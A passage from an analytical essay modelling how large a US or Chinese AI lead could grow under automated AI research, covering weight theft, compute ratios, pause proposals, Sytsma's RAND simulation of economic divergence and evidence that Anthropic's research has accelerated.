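A compute disadvantage alone would not restore such a lag quickly. With a λ of 0.5, the scenario's Chinese project progresses at 71–82% of the leader's pace, as calculated earlier. After a theft of the latest model, the lead would therefore grow by only two to three and a half months a year. A lag of three to six months so soon after the theft requires an older stolen version, a delay in putting it to use, a larger λ or some other handicap.

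### Stolen research secrets

A follower that steals model weights gets the leader's AI workers, but not necessarily the methods that produced them. It might lack the training data, the code and the record of failed experiments, all of which it would need to build a successor efficiently. The stolen model could help reconstruct these, and the follower could distill it without the limits on public access.

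Stolen research secrets are no use until the follower has trained a model with them, which may take three months, but they can then improve every later model. They could help a lot, since some developers have been found to be 61 times (1.8 OOMs) more efficient than others. That figure compares developers in general, so the advantage of US companies over the best Chinese ones is probably much smaller.

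An explosion would make stolen secrets go out of date faster. If a follower took three months to put a stolen method to use, the leader would by then be 1.1 OOMs further on in Davidson and Houlden's median run, and would long since have improved the method. Thieves would also struggle to find the useful results, because millions of automated researchers would produce more than anyone outside could evaluate, and most would be dead ends. A thief that had also stolen the weights could use the model to sort the results.

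### Whether copying would be too slow

祁 argues that less knowledge is spreading from US companies just as those companies gain more from using their own models in research. Chinese developers used to learn from better US models through distillation, so US progress partly helped them catch up. If US companies block distillation and use their best models to build the next generation, their progress speeds up their own research without helping Chinese developers. 祁 adds that there is not yet enough evidence that such a structural gap has formed.

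Anthropic's *2028* suggests that stopping both distillation and China's illicit or indirect access to US chips could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter restrictions on them, so it has a stake in the estimate. The lower end is still plausible, because adding the two to nine months for distillation to the current lead gives 7 to 17 months, before any effect from chips.

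But the channels are hard to close. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely. AI could also speed up copying. A follower whose own systems were close to full automation could use them to reconstruct a rival's method in days, though it would still have to train a model using that method.

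The argument from speed is strong for published ideas, staff movement and distillation from the leader's products, all of which usually require a new training run. It is weaker for access to an automated researcher, which the leader can refuse to sell, and weakest for stolen weights, which the thief can run at once. A leader that kept its best models secret would block most ordinary copying but would also give rivals a stronger reason to steal them.

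## Working through leads of three, six and twelve months

This section combines the earlier steps into one calculation for each lead. The results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody knows how fast an automated AI company would progress. The paths are simple, so readers can easily redo the arithmetic with other values.

### The combined table

The calculation makes these assumptions:

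- Outside the burst, both sides progress at one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year.
- The leader automates its research fully at month 0. Its burst lasts 12 months at an even pace.
- The burst contains either three or ten years of ordinary progress, which means 3 or 10 OOMs.
- The follower automates its research later by exactly the length of the lead, then makes the same amount of progress in its own burst.
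- In the half-pace cases, the follower has a quarter of the leader's chips and λ is 0.5, so its burst takes 24 months. The shortage does not slow it before or after the burst.
- In the theft case, the follower steals the leader's latest model at month 12. Otherwise, the follower learns nothing that would shorten the lead.
- In the waiting case, the leader makes no progress for 90 days before its burst, and the follower does not wait.

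The table shows the largest gap, in OOMs, from the follower's full automation onward.

| Case | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | Leads after both bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Three years of progress in one | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Ten years of progress in one | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 3, 6 and 12 months |
| Three years in one, follower at half pace | 1.9 | 2.25 | 3 | 15, 18 and 24 months |
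| The same, with a theft at month 12 | 1.9 | 2.25 | 3 | None |
| Three years in one, leader waits 90 days | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0, 3 and 9 months |

All the cases are possible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy institute, notes that full automation might only keep the current trend going, which is the case without a burst. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought, a burst of at least three years is more likely than not, and one of at least ten years is unlikely but possible.

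Central estimates lie between the two bursts. In the simulation's median run, the leader gains 4.4 OOMs in the first year. Ryan Greenblatt's median estimate, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, is 6 OOMs over the same period. At an even pace, a gain of 6 OOMs in a year would make a six-month lead worth 3 OOMs.

### The arithmetic for six months

The next table shows both sides' levels through the three-year burst. Levels are measured in OOMs above the point of full automation, so a follower six months behind starts at −0.5.

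| Month | Leader | Follower at equal pace | Gap | Follower at half pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 18 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

If both developers progress at the same pace once they automate their research, the gap widens only while the leader alone has done so. In the first six months, the leader gains 1.5 OOMs and the follower gains 0.5. Both then progress at the same speed until the leader's burst ends. Over the next six months, the follower gains one OOM more than the leader, and the gap returns to its original size.

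A follower at half pace has gained only 0.75 OOM when the leader's burst ends. It needs another 18 months to finish its own, and the leader gains 1.5 OOMs in that time. The remaining gap of 1.5 OOMs is equivalent to 18 months at the ordinary pace. The extra twelve months follow from a simple rule:

months added to the lead = length of the leader's burst × (1 ÷ follower's relative pace − 1)

Under this rule, the size of the burst does not affect the final lead. If the leader made ten years of progress in one year and the follower moved at half that pace, a six-month lead would produce a peak capability gap of 7.5 OOMs, but the lead would still settle at 18 months.

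A chip advantage adds most to the peak gap when the lead is short. With four times the follower's chips, a leader three months ahead reaches a peak gap of 1.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of 0.75, which is larger than the peak gap for a leader six months ahead with no chip advantage. With a twelve-month lead, the peak gap stays at 3 OOMs because the follower has not begun its burst when the leader finishes.

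Half pace is a reasonable central value. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Those figures imply a λ of 0.51.

The assumption that the follower returns to full speed after its burst favors the follower. If the chip shortage kept its pace at half the leader's, the lead would keep growing by about six months a year.

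### A theft at month 12

If the lagging side stole the leader's latest model at month 12, it would close any gap in the table, whether 0.75 or 10 OOMs. It would skip the rest of its own burst, or the whole burst if it was twelve months behind. The two sides would then stay level under the table's assumptions, but a continuing chip shortage would reopen the gap.

How much the leader loses from the theft depends on how the race would have gone without it. A follower six months behind and moving at the leader's pace would have closed most of the gap by month 18 anyway, so the theft brings its progress forward by six months, whereas a follower moving at half the leader's pace would have remained 18 months behind.

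The age of the stolen version also matters more in a faster burst. At month 12, a three-month-old version is 0.75 OOM behind the latest one in the three-year burst and 2.5 OOMs behind in the ten-year burst. Taking three months to put a stolen model to use would set the thief back by the same amount if the leader's burst were still running, but by only 0.25 OOM once it had ended. A thief therefore gains most by stealing the leader's model just after progress has slowed. Parrack argues that the US lead is largely illusory as long as China could take it by stealing weights or secrets, and that slower development would give companies time to improve their security.

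### What a pause costs the leader

A leader can also use up its lead deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general pause but calls for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. This wait would start at 60 to 90 days (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), and a government agency could lengthen it.

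If the leader waited 90 days at full automation and the follower did not, a three-month lead would disappear, and both sides would begin their bursts on the same day. A six-month lead would shrink to three months and a twelve-month lead to nine. In practice, the leader would keep using older systems to improve its AI during the wait. At one OOM a year, this would add 0.25 OOM over the 90 days, raising the peak capability gaps for the three leads from 0, 0.75 and 2.25 OOMs to 0.25, 1 and 2.5.

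The proposal would apply to later models too, so the delays would add up. Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of a 60–90 day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the median estimate, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. The second delay is longer than a three-month lead and would use up more than half of a six-month one.

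Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, which could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the explosion would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also postponed a training run by six weeks. In the model, this causes a delay of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

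Stronger measures would cause delays longer than most of the leads considered here. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, as long as the longest lead in the table.

A US slowdown would probably also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker US models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. A three-month pause would therefore use up less than three months of lead, as in Gan's economic model.

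Having more chips also helps the leader. Suppose it waits until its whole lead is gone, then goes through the three-year burst with four times the follower's chips. It is still 1.5 OOMs ahead when its burst ends and 12 months ahead after both bursts. This supports Parrack's view that the main US advantage is compute rather than a few months of research. Parrack suggests that the United States could give research twice as much compute as China does and use the rest for safety and security. With a λ of 0.5, US research would be about 1.4 times as fast as China's.

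Parrack adds that AI labs might lose little time by slowing down, because OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. IFP proposes keeping the chips in use by moving compute from the riskiest research to serving customers, developing applications and making AI safer.

People who want a slowdown disagree about whether the US lead is long enough for one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. A lead of three to twelve months allows a pause of weeks or months, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the safety work would take.

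### What an OOM means in ability

It is hard to infer what the better system can do from a gap in effective compute. Greenblatt's estimate is one of the few attempts to convert OOMs of effective compute into ability. It covers progress from better software on the same chips, after AI has matched top human researchers.

For each OOM, Greenblatt guesses that a company could run three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. A standard deviation here measures the spread of ability within one profession. In a profession of two million people, someone five standard deviations above the median would be slightly better than the best person.

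A million-fold increase, or 6 OOMs, therefore means roughly 1,000 times as many copies, four times the speed and a gain in ability larger than the gap between the median professional and the best. Greenblatt imagines a company that starts with 20,000 AI researchers, each working at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million people. After 6 OOMs, the company has 20 million AI researchers working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to four billion people, and each is far more able than any human.

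The next table applies the same rates to gaps that appear above. It assumes that both sides have equally many chips.

| Gap | Copies, leader to follower | Speed, leader to follower | Difference in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 1.7 times | 1.1 times | 0.6 standard deviations |
| 1.5 OOMs | 5 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 2.25 OOMs | 12 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 standard deviations |
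| 3 OOMs | 27 times | 2 times | 3.6 standard deviations |
| 5 OOMs | 240 times | 3 times | 6 standard deviations |

A follower with a quarter of the chips can run only a quarter as many copies. In the half-pace case with a six-month lead, the leader could run almost 50 times as many copies at the peak, and each would be faster and more capable.

The evidence for these rates is thin, and Greenblatt describes the analysis as unusually speculative. The figure for ability comes partly from exam results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US university entrance exam, and by 1.2 on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Greenblatt guesses that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation per OOM of compute on programming and mathematics contests. But a comparison with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught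 itself the board game Go, suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM, and the relationship between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6.

At 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM, a gap of 1.5 OOMs would be worth 3 to 6 standard deviations instead of 1.8. The 1.8 figure could also be too high, because extra ability may stop helping in some fields soon after AI passes the best people. Any estimate for the 10-OOM gap in the combined table would go well beyond even Greenblatt's example. The number of extra copies and their speed are somewhat easier to interpret, but a company could choose more copies with less ability, or fewer copies with more ability.

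### From a capability gap to usable power

A better model has no effect outside the company until someone uses it. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the US lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to integrate AI. Aaron Estes, a former US defense and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. Military AI needs clean data, secure places to run, clear authority and connections to old equipment. Most of it also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

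A follower that deploys faster could make up for weaker models. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* says China's strength is using technology across factories, transport and public services. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy in which China accepts models one or two years behind but builds them into robots, drones and missile targeting, while the better US models mostly answer questions in data centers. It says this strategy makes sense only to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself.

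The usual reply is that a large enough gap would differ in kind from a smaller one. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay Situational Awareness predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Greenblatt gives about a 50% chance that the AI systems in the 6-OOM example could, within a year, make technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing.

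AI could also speed up its own adoption by writing and testing the software that connects it to older systems. Cyberattacks need little new equipment, so an advantage there might be usable within days. But people would still have to grant AI legal authority, and factories would take time to build even if AI designed them.

How long the gap lasts is therefore as important as how large it gets. With a six-month lead and a three-year burst in which both sides move at the same pace, the gap exceeds one order of magnitude from month 3 to month 15. An army that needed two years to adopt a new system would still be adopting it when the follower had almost caught up. If the follower moved at half the leader's pace, the gap would stay above one order of magnitude indefinitely, and the same army would have time to use the system.

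The objection is strongest against a short lead without a burst, where the gap is only 0.25 orders of magnitude. It is weakest against the ten-year burst, where AI might become able to remove many of the obstacles itself. In between, the leader's usable power depends heavily on which tasks it attempts first.

Chips affect how much a country can do with AI, even when its rival's models are equally good. Parrack puts the US advantage in total compute at about nine to one, so the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China at equal capability. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. This advantage depends on US companies and agencies finding useful work for the AI systems, but it remains even if China catches up in software.

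### The assumptions that matter most

The next table starts from a six-month lead, a three-year burst and a follower at half pace, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Peak gap | Lead after both bursts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 OOMs | 18 months |
| The burst contains ten years of progress | 7.5 OOMs | 18 months |
| The burst takes four months instead of twelve | 3.2 OOMs | 10 months |
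| A year of ordinary progress is worth 2 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs | 18 months |
| The follower has half the leader's chips | 1.9 OOMs | 11 months |
| The follower has a tenth of the leader's chips | 2.5 OOMs | 32 months |
| λ is 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 2.5 OOMs | 28 months |

The peak gap, when the danger is greatest, depends most on how much progress the leader makes during the burst. How long the leader stays ahead depends most on the follower's relative research speed, and that speed depends on chips and λ. Analysts need better estimates of the burst to answer the first question and of the follower's speed to answer the second. A successful theft would matter more than either, because it could remove the whole gap.

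A tenth of the leader's chips is a plausible figure for a follower, given the tenfold shortage that Epoch AI describes at many Chinese companies, although a national project would have more. Assuming an even pace of progress could also understate the gap from a short lead. If the leader made three years of progress in four months, as in many of Forethought's simulation runs, a three-month lead would become a gap of 2.25 OOMs even against an equally fast follower, three times the figure in the combined table.

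## Comparing the result with a simulation of two rival economies

The calculations so far compare AI systems over two or three years. They leave out how a capability gap affects the two countries' economies and how a richer economy then speeds up AI development. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates both effects over 20 years for head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

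A country has a *decisive economic advantage* if feedback between its AI, its economy and its investment keeps widening an early lead, so that its rival cannot restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma adapted the term from *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. The economic version describes the resources a country would have, regardless of how it intended to use them.

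### Three linked gaps

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that people can. Three gaps separate them. The technology gap, *T*, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each worker, human or AI. The deployment gap, *D*, is how much more AI labor the leader's economy uses. The hardware gap, *H*, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means a twofold lead and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead.

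The technology gap changes at this rate:

dT/dt = a₁ + f × T + u × min(D, H)

Here a₁ is a temporary outside advantage, such as more effective researchers. The self-feedback, *f*, is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth, and *u* is how much the leader learns from using AI on a large scale. The equation uses the smaller of *D* and *H* because the leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

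The deployment gap has a similar equation:

dD/dt = a₂ + q × T − d × D − b × max(D − H, 0)

Better technology speeds up adoption at rate *q*, and the follower's own adoption closes the gap at rate *d*. The last term slows deployment when deployment outgrows the hardware.

The hardware gap depends on the income gap, *Y*:

dH/dt = a₃ + m × Y − h × H

The leader reinvests part of its extra income in hardware at rate *m*, while the follower's own construction closes the gap at rate *h*.

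Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and equipment. With *fast capital*, investment responds to higher productivity at once, and the income gap is T + D, or T + H if hardware is scarce. With *slow capital*, investment takes years to respond, so at first the income gap is only 70% of that sum.

### When a gap feeds itself

The sign of *f* determines whether a technology gap grows or fades by itself. If *f* is −0.14, the gap halves in about five years, because the follower imitates the leader and knowledge spreads. If *f* is 0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. The gap is the logarithm of the productivity ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader that was 1.5 times as productive as the follower would be 2.25 times as productive after 1.4 years, 5 times after 2.8 and 26 times after 4.2.

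The threshold at which *r* equals 1 plays much the same role in the software models. In the earlier example with an *r* of 1.5, the capability gap from a six-month lead grew in the first six months about as fast as it would with an *f* of 0.33. Between months 10 and 19, it grew as if *f* were 1.6, more than three times the highest value Sytsma allows. Growth in the software models keeps accelerating as software improves, whereas Sytsma's simulation keeps *f* constant for 20 years. Sytsma's intelligence explosion is therefore much slower than those in the software models.

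### Four thousand runs

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma used the Monte Carlo method, drawing each coefficient independently and uniformly from a wide range for every run.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range, per year |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂, a₃ | Leader's temporary advantages | 0 to 1 |
| f | Self-feedback of the technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| u | Learning from AI in use | 0 to 1 |
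| q | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
| d | Fading of the deployment gap | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| h | Fading of the hardware gap | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| b | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| m | Reinvestment of income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Sytsma based the range for how quickly the deployment gap fades on how quickly smartphones spread, and the range for the hardware gap on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centers. No comparable evidence exists for *u* and *q*, so their ranges run from no effect to a dominant one.

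In this model, a head start is the period during which the leader has its outside advantages, which fade afterward. It is not a time lead, so the three-month rows below do not describe a follower that is three months behind. With advantages of average strength and no feedback, a three-month head start would leave the leader's technology about 13% more productive by the end of that period, and a 24-month head start would leave it 2.7 times as productive.

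Sytsma ran 500 simulations for each combination of head start and capital speed.

| Head start | Capital | Gap fades | Gap diverges but stays below a hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
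| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The gap fades in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start lasts. A longer head start mainly makes divergence more severe, because the feedback amplifies a larger initial gap. With fast capital, 58% of the diverging runs reach a hundredfold income gap after a three-month head start, compared with 79% after a 24-month one. With slow capital, extreme gaps still occur, but later.

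The constant share of runs in which the gap fades is less informative than it looks, because it follows from the form of the equations. In a linear model, whether a gap grows or shrinks depends on the coefficients and hardly at all on the gap's initial size. Sytsma's equations therefore cannot represent the effect of a lead that outlasts the leader's burst.

A hundredfold income gap is extreme. If the two economies started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to reach it. Lowering the threshold to fiftyfold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it. The runs that diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap hardly give the leader a decisive advantage, since its income in year 20 is on average only 30% higher than the follower's.

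### Entrenching a lead through reinvestment

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *f*. They took about ten years on average. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the fastest took about three years. Runs without self-reinforcing technology took a median of about 14.5 years.

In 80 of the remaining 82 runs, the cause was reinvestment. The leader earned more from AI, spent part of the income on hardware, ran more AI and learned from using it, which raised its income again. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. With fast capital, scarce hardware and a negative *f*, the loop makes the gap grow if:

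u × m > |f| × (h − m)

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is how strongly the gaps fade. Suppose *u* is 0.5, *f* is −0.15 and *h* is 0.235. The values of *u* and *h* are near the middle of their ranges, and *f* is near the middle of its negative values. If *m* is 0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.028, so the gap slowly fades. If *m* is 0.1, the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.020, so the gap grows.

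The lowest value of *m*, 0.003, represents extra spending on AI infrastructure of about 0.3% of national output a year. As a share of world output, cloud spending in late 2025 was close to that, at about $410 billion a year. At that value, the loop in the example is more than 20 times too weak. The highest value represents 10% of output, which would be a wartime mobilization. Reinvestment can therefore entrench a lead without an intelligence explosion, but probably only if countries spend far more on AI than they did in 2025.

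In the other two runs, the leader pulled ahead by learning from AI in use, without help from reinvestment. This loop requires u × q to exceed |f| × d, which is easy to meet, since in the middle of the ranges u × q is 0.25 and |f| × d is 0.03. The loop rarely leads to dominance on its own because deployment soon outgrows the hardware, and further growth then depends on reinvestment.

The combined table in the previous section keeps the compute ratio constant, so it leaves out the reinvestment loop. If the leader used its temporary advantage to earn more and buy chips faster than the follower could, the follower would begin its own burst with a worse compute ratio. A short lead in AI research could then lengthen, even if software had reached its ceiling.

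### Intervening after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested two packages of measures that a follower could use to try to prevent a hundredfold gap, starting once the leader's income was five times its own. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. *Ecosystem containment* limits the leader's sales in other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each package prevented by year 20.

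| Package and strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

If technology reinforced itself, even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gaps it failed to prevent by only 1.3 years on average. Denial worked better when the follower acted earlier, and strong early denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. Without self-reinforcing technology, timing mattered less for a follower that could act forcefully.

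The interventions did poorly against an explosion partly because they were small. Weak, medium and strong denial lowered *f* by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, while positive values of *f* ran up to 0.50. Those reductions would turn 4%, 8% and 12% of the positive draws negative, which is close to the shares of hundredfold gaps that denial prevented. The match may be partly a coincidence, because a gap also counts as prevented if it is only delayed past year 20. Even so, the results show only that modest late action fails.

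Neither package includes theft. In Sytsma's equations, a theft could reset the technology gap to zero, but the leader would still have more AI in use and more hardware, and learning from them would reopen the gap.

### How much the assumptions decide

Of all runs, 51% reached a hundredfold income gap, but like Tadepalli's 49%, that share depends on the assumed ranges. Sytsma drew *f* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws were positive, and therefore explosive, by assumption. About 78% of the runs with a positive *f* reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If only a quarter of the draws had been positive and the results within each group had stayed the same, the total would have fallen to about 24%. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible outcomes, not a forecast.

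The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation that starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates. Software that doubles in efficiency every six months improves by 1.4 log points a year. If automated research made this four times as fast, it would add 4.2 log points a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this counts toward general technology and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can:

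upper limit = 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.50. Studies of where AI progress comes from give some support for the half, but the quarter is a guess. If a tenth survived, the limit would be 0.21 and only 41% of draws would be explosive. If half survived, the limit would be 1.05.

This calculation also gives a steady difference in growth between the two countries, whereas the model multiplies *f* by the existing gap. The calculation and the model agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as productive as the follower's. The gap widens more slowly in the model than in the calculation below that level, and faster above it.

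A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes only the leader has automated AI research. With a lead of three to twelve months, that would be true only for that long, unless the follower's progress stalled. The simulation keeps *f* constant for 20 years, and the average explosive run takes about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap. By then, a follower six months behind would probably have finished its own burst. Keeping *f* positive for 20 years might still be reasonable if the leader kept finding new sources of growth, but automated software research alone does not justify it.

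Another assumption in the equations is that the follower never catches up faster when it is further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that a larger gap might make imitation more rewarding, and that with this effect added, the gap would grow forever in fewer runs. In the others, it would settle at a very large but finite size.

Copying could also be much faster than the simulation assumes. In Gan's model, learning from the leader closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, or about 72% in a year if nothing reopens it. The fastest fading in Sytsma's simulation closes 26% of the technology gap in a year. Neither rate is a measurement, but if copying were as fast as in Gan's model and continued after automation, it would outweigh even the strongest self-feedback in Sytsma's range.

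### Income is not capability

The hundredfold gap is in income, so it cannot be converted into orders of magnitude of effective compute. With fast capital and enough hardware, a gap that size could mean that the leader's technology was ten times as productive and its use of AI multiplied its workforce ten times as much, or that technology was equal and deployment differed a hundredfold. Income is also a poor guide to the capability gap in the first year or two after full automation, when that gap may already be at its largest but the economy has hardly changed.

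The model assumes that AI can do all human work. Sytsma shows that if AI were an imperfect substitute for people, the size of the effect of deployment differences on income would change, but a decisive advantage would still be possible. The model also assumes that AI systems stay reliable and under control.

Trade is a larger omission. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that if larger economies grow faster, a country's growth depends on the size of its trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. It would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. This is conceivable, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the US share to about 70%.

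Trade would also spread the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so US companies would earn the most by selling AI labor to foreign manufacturers, who would then build the machines abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop this spread, probably with its allies. If Forethought is right, the fading rates in Sytsma's model depend partly on what governments allow companies to sell abroad.

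In all of Sytsma's runs, the leader starts ahead or level in technology, deployment and hardware. The actual rivalry may be less one-sided, because China is good at deploying technology on a large scale. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, found that China could catch up with US output, though they assumed that AI spreads faster in China. In Sytsma's equations, a follower that used more AI than the leader would learn more from it, which would narrow the technology gap. If *f* were positive, the outcome would depend on whether that learning could close the gap before self-feedback made it too large.

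## Checking whether the US lead is already compounding

The outcome of Sytsma's simulation depends mostly on whether a technology gap makes itself wider. By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at US companies that analysts could look for this effect in real data.

A lead *compounds* if the AI that puts the leader ahead also speeds up the leader's research, and the follower doesn't get the same boost when it reaches the same level. The lead then grows in months as well as in orders of magnitude. This requires that the leader's progress is speeding up, that AI research labor is the cause, and that the follower isn't speeding up equally. A widening capability gap doesn't show that a lead is compounding, because even a constant lead in months produces one when progress accelerates.

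### The pace of US progress

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

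The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit about equally well.

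Data from public models alone would also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change of pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the rest of the case, because they cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

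Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because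 of the progress it expected, not progress it had observed.

A doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress does not mean that the US frontier is moving twice as fast. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so some of its later acceleration may be catching up with other US companies. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speedup fell to a factor of 1.4. That figure is the better guide to a national lead, which depends only on the best US model.

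Epoch AI's public index has since moved in the same direction. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, set a record of 174 points. The trend line used earlier to measure the lead reaches about 168 when extended to that date, so the model arrived roughly five months ahead of the trend. The US models released in February and March were within a point of the line. A week after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, so the jump is not limited to Anthropic.

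If the frontier was on the line in mid-June, it rose at about 29 points a year from then to November, twice the earlier rate. If the final score is off by up to 2.5 points, the rate could be anywhere from 23 to 36. US progress has therefore very probably sped up, but a few months of data cannot show that the doubling will last.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

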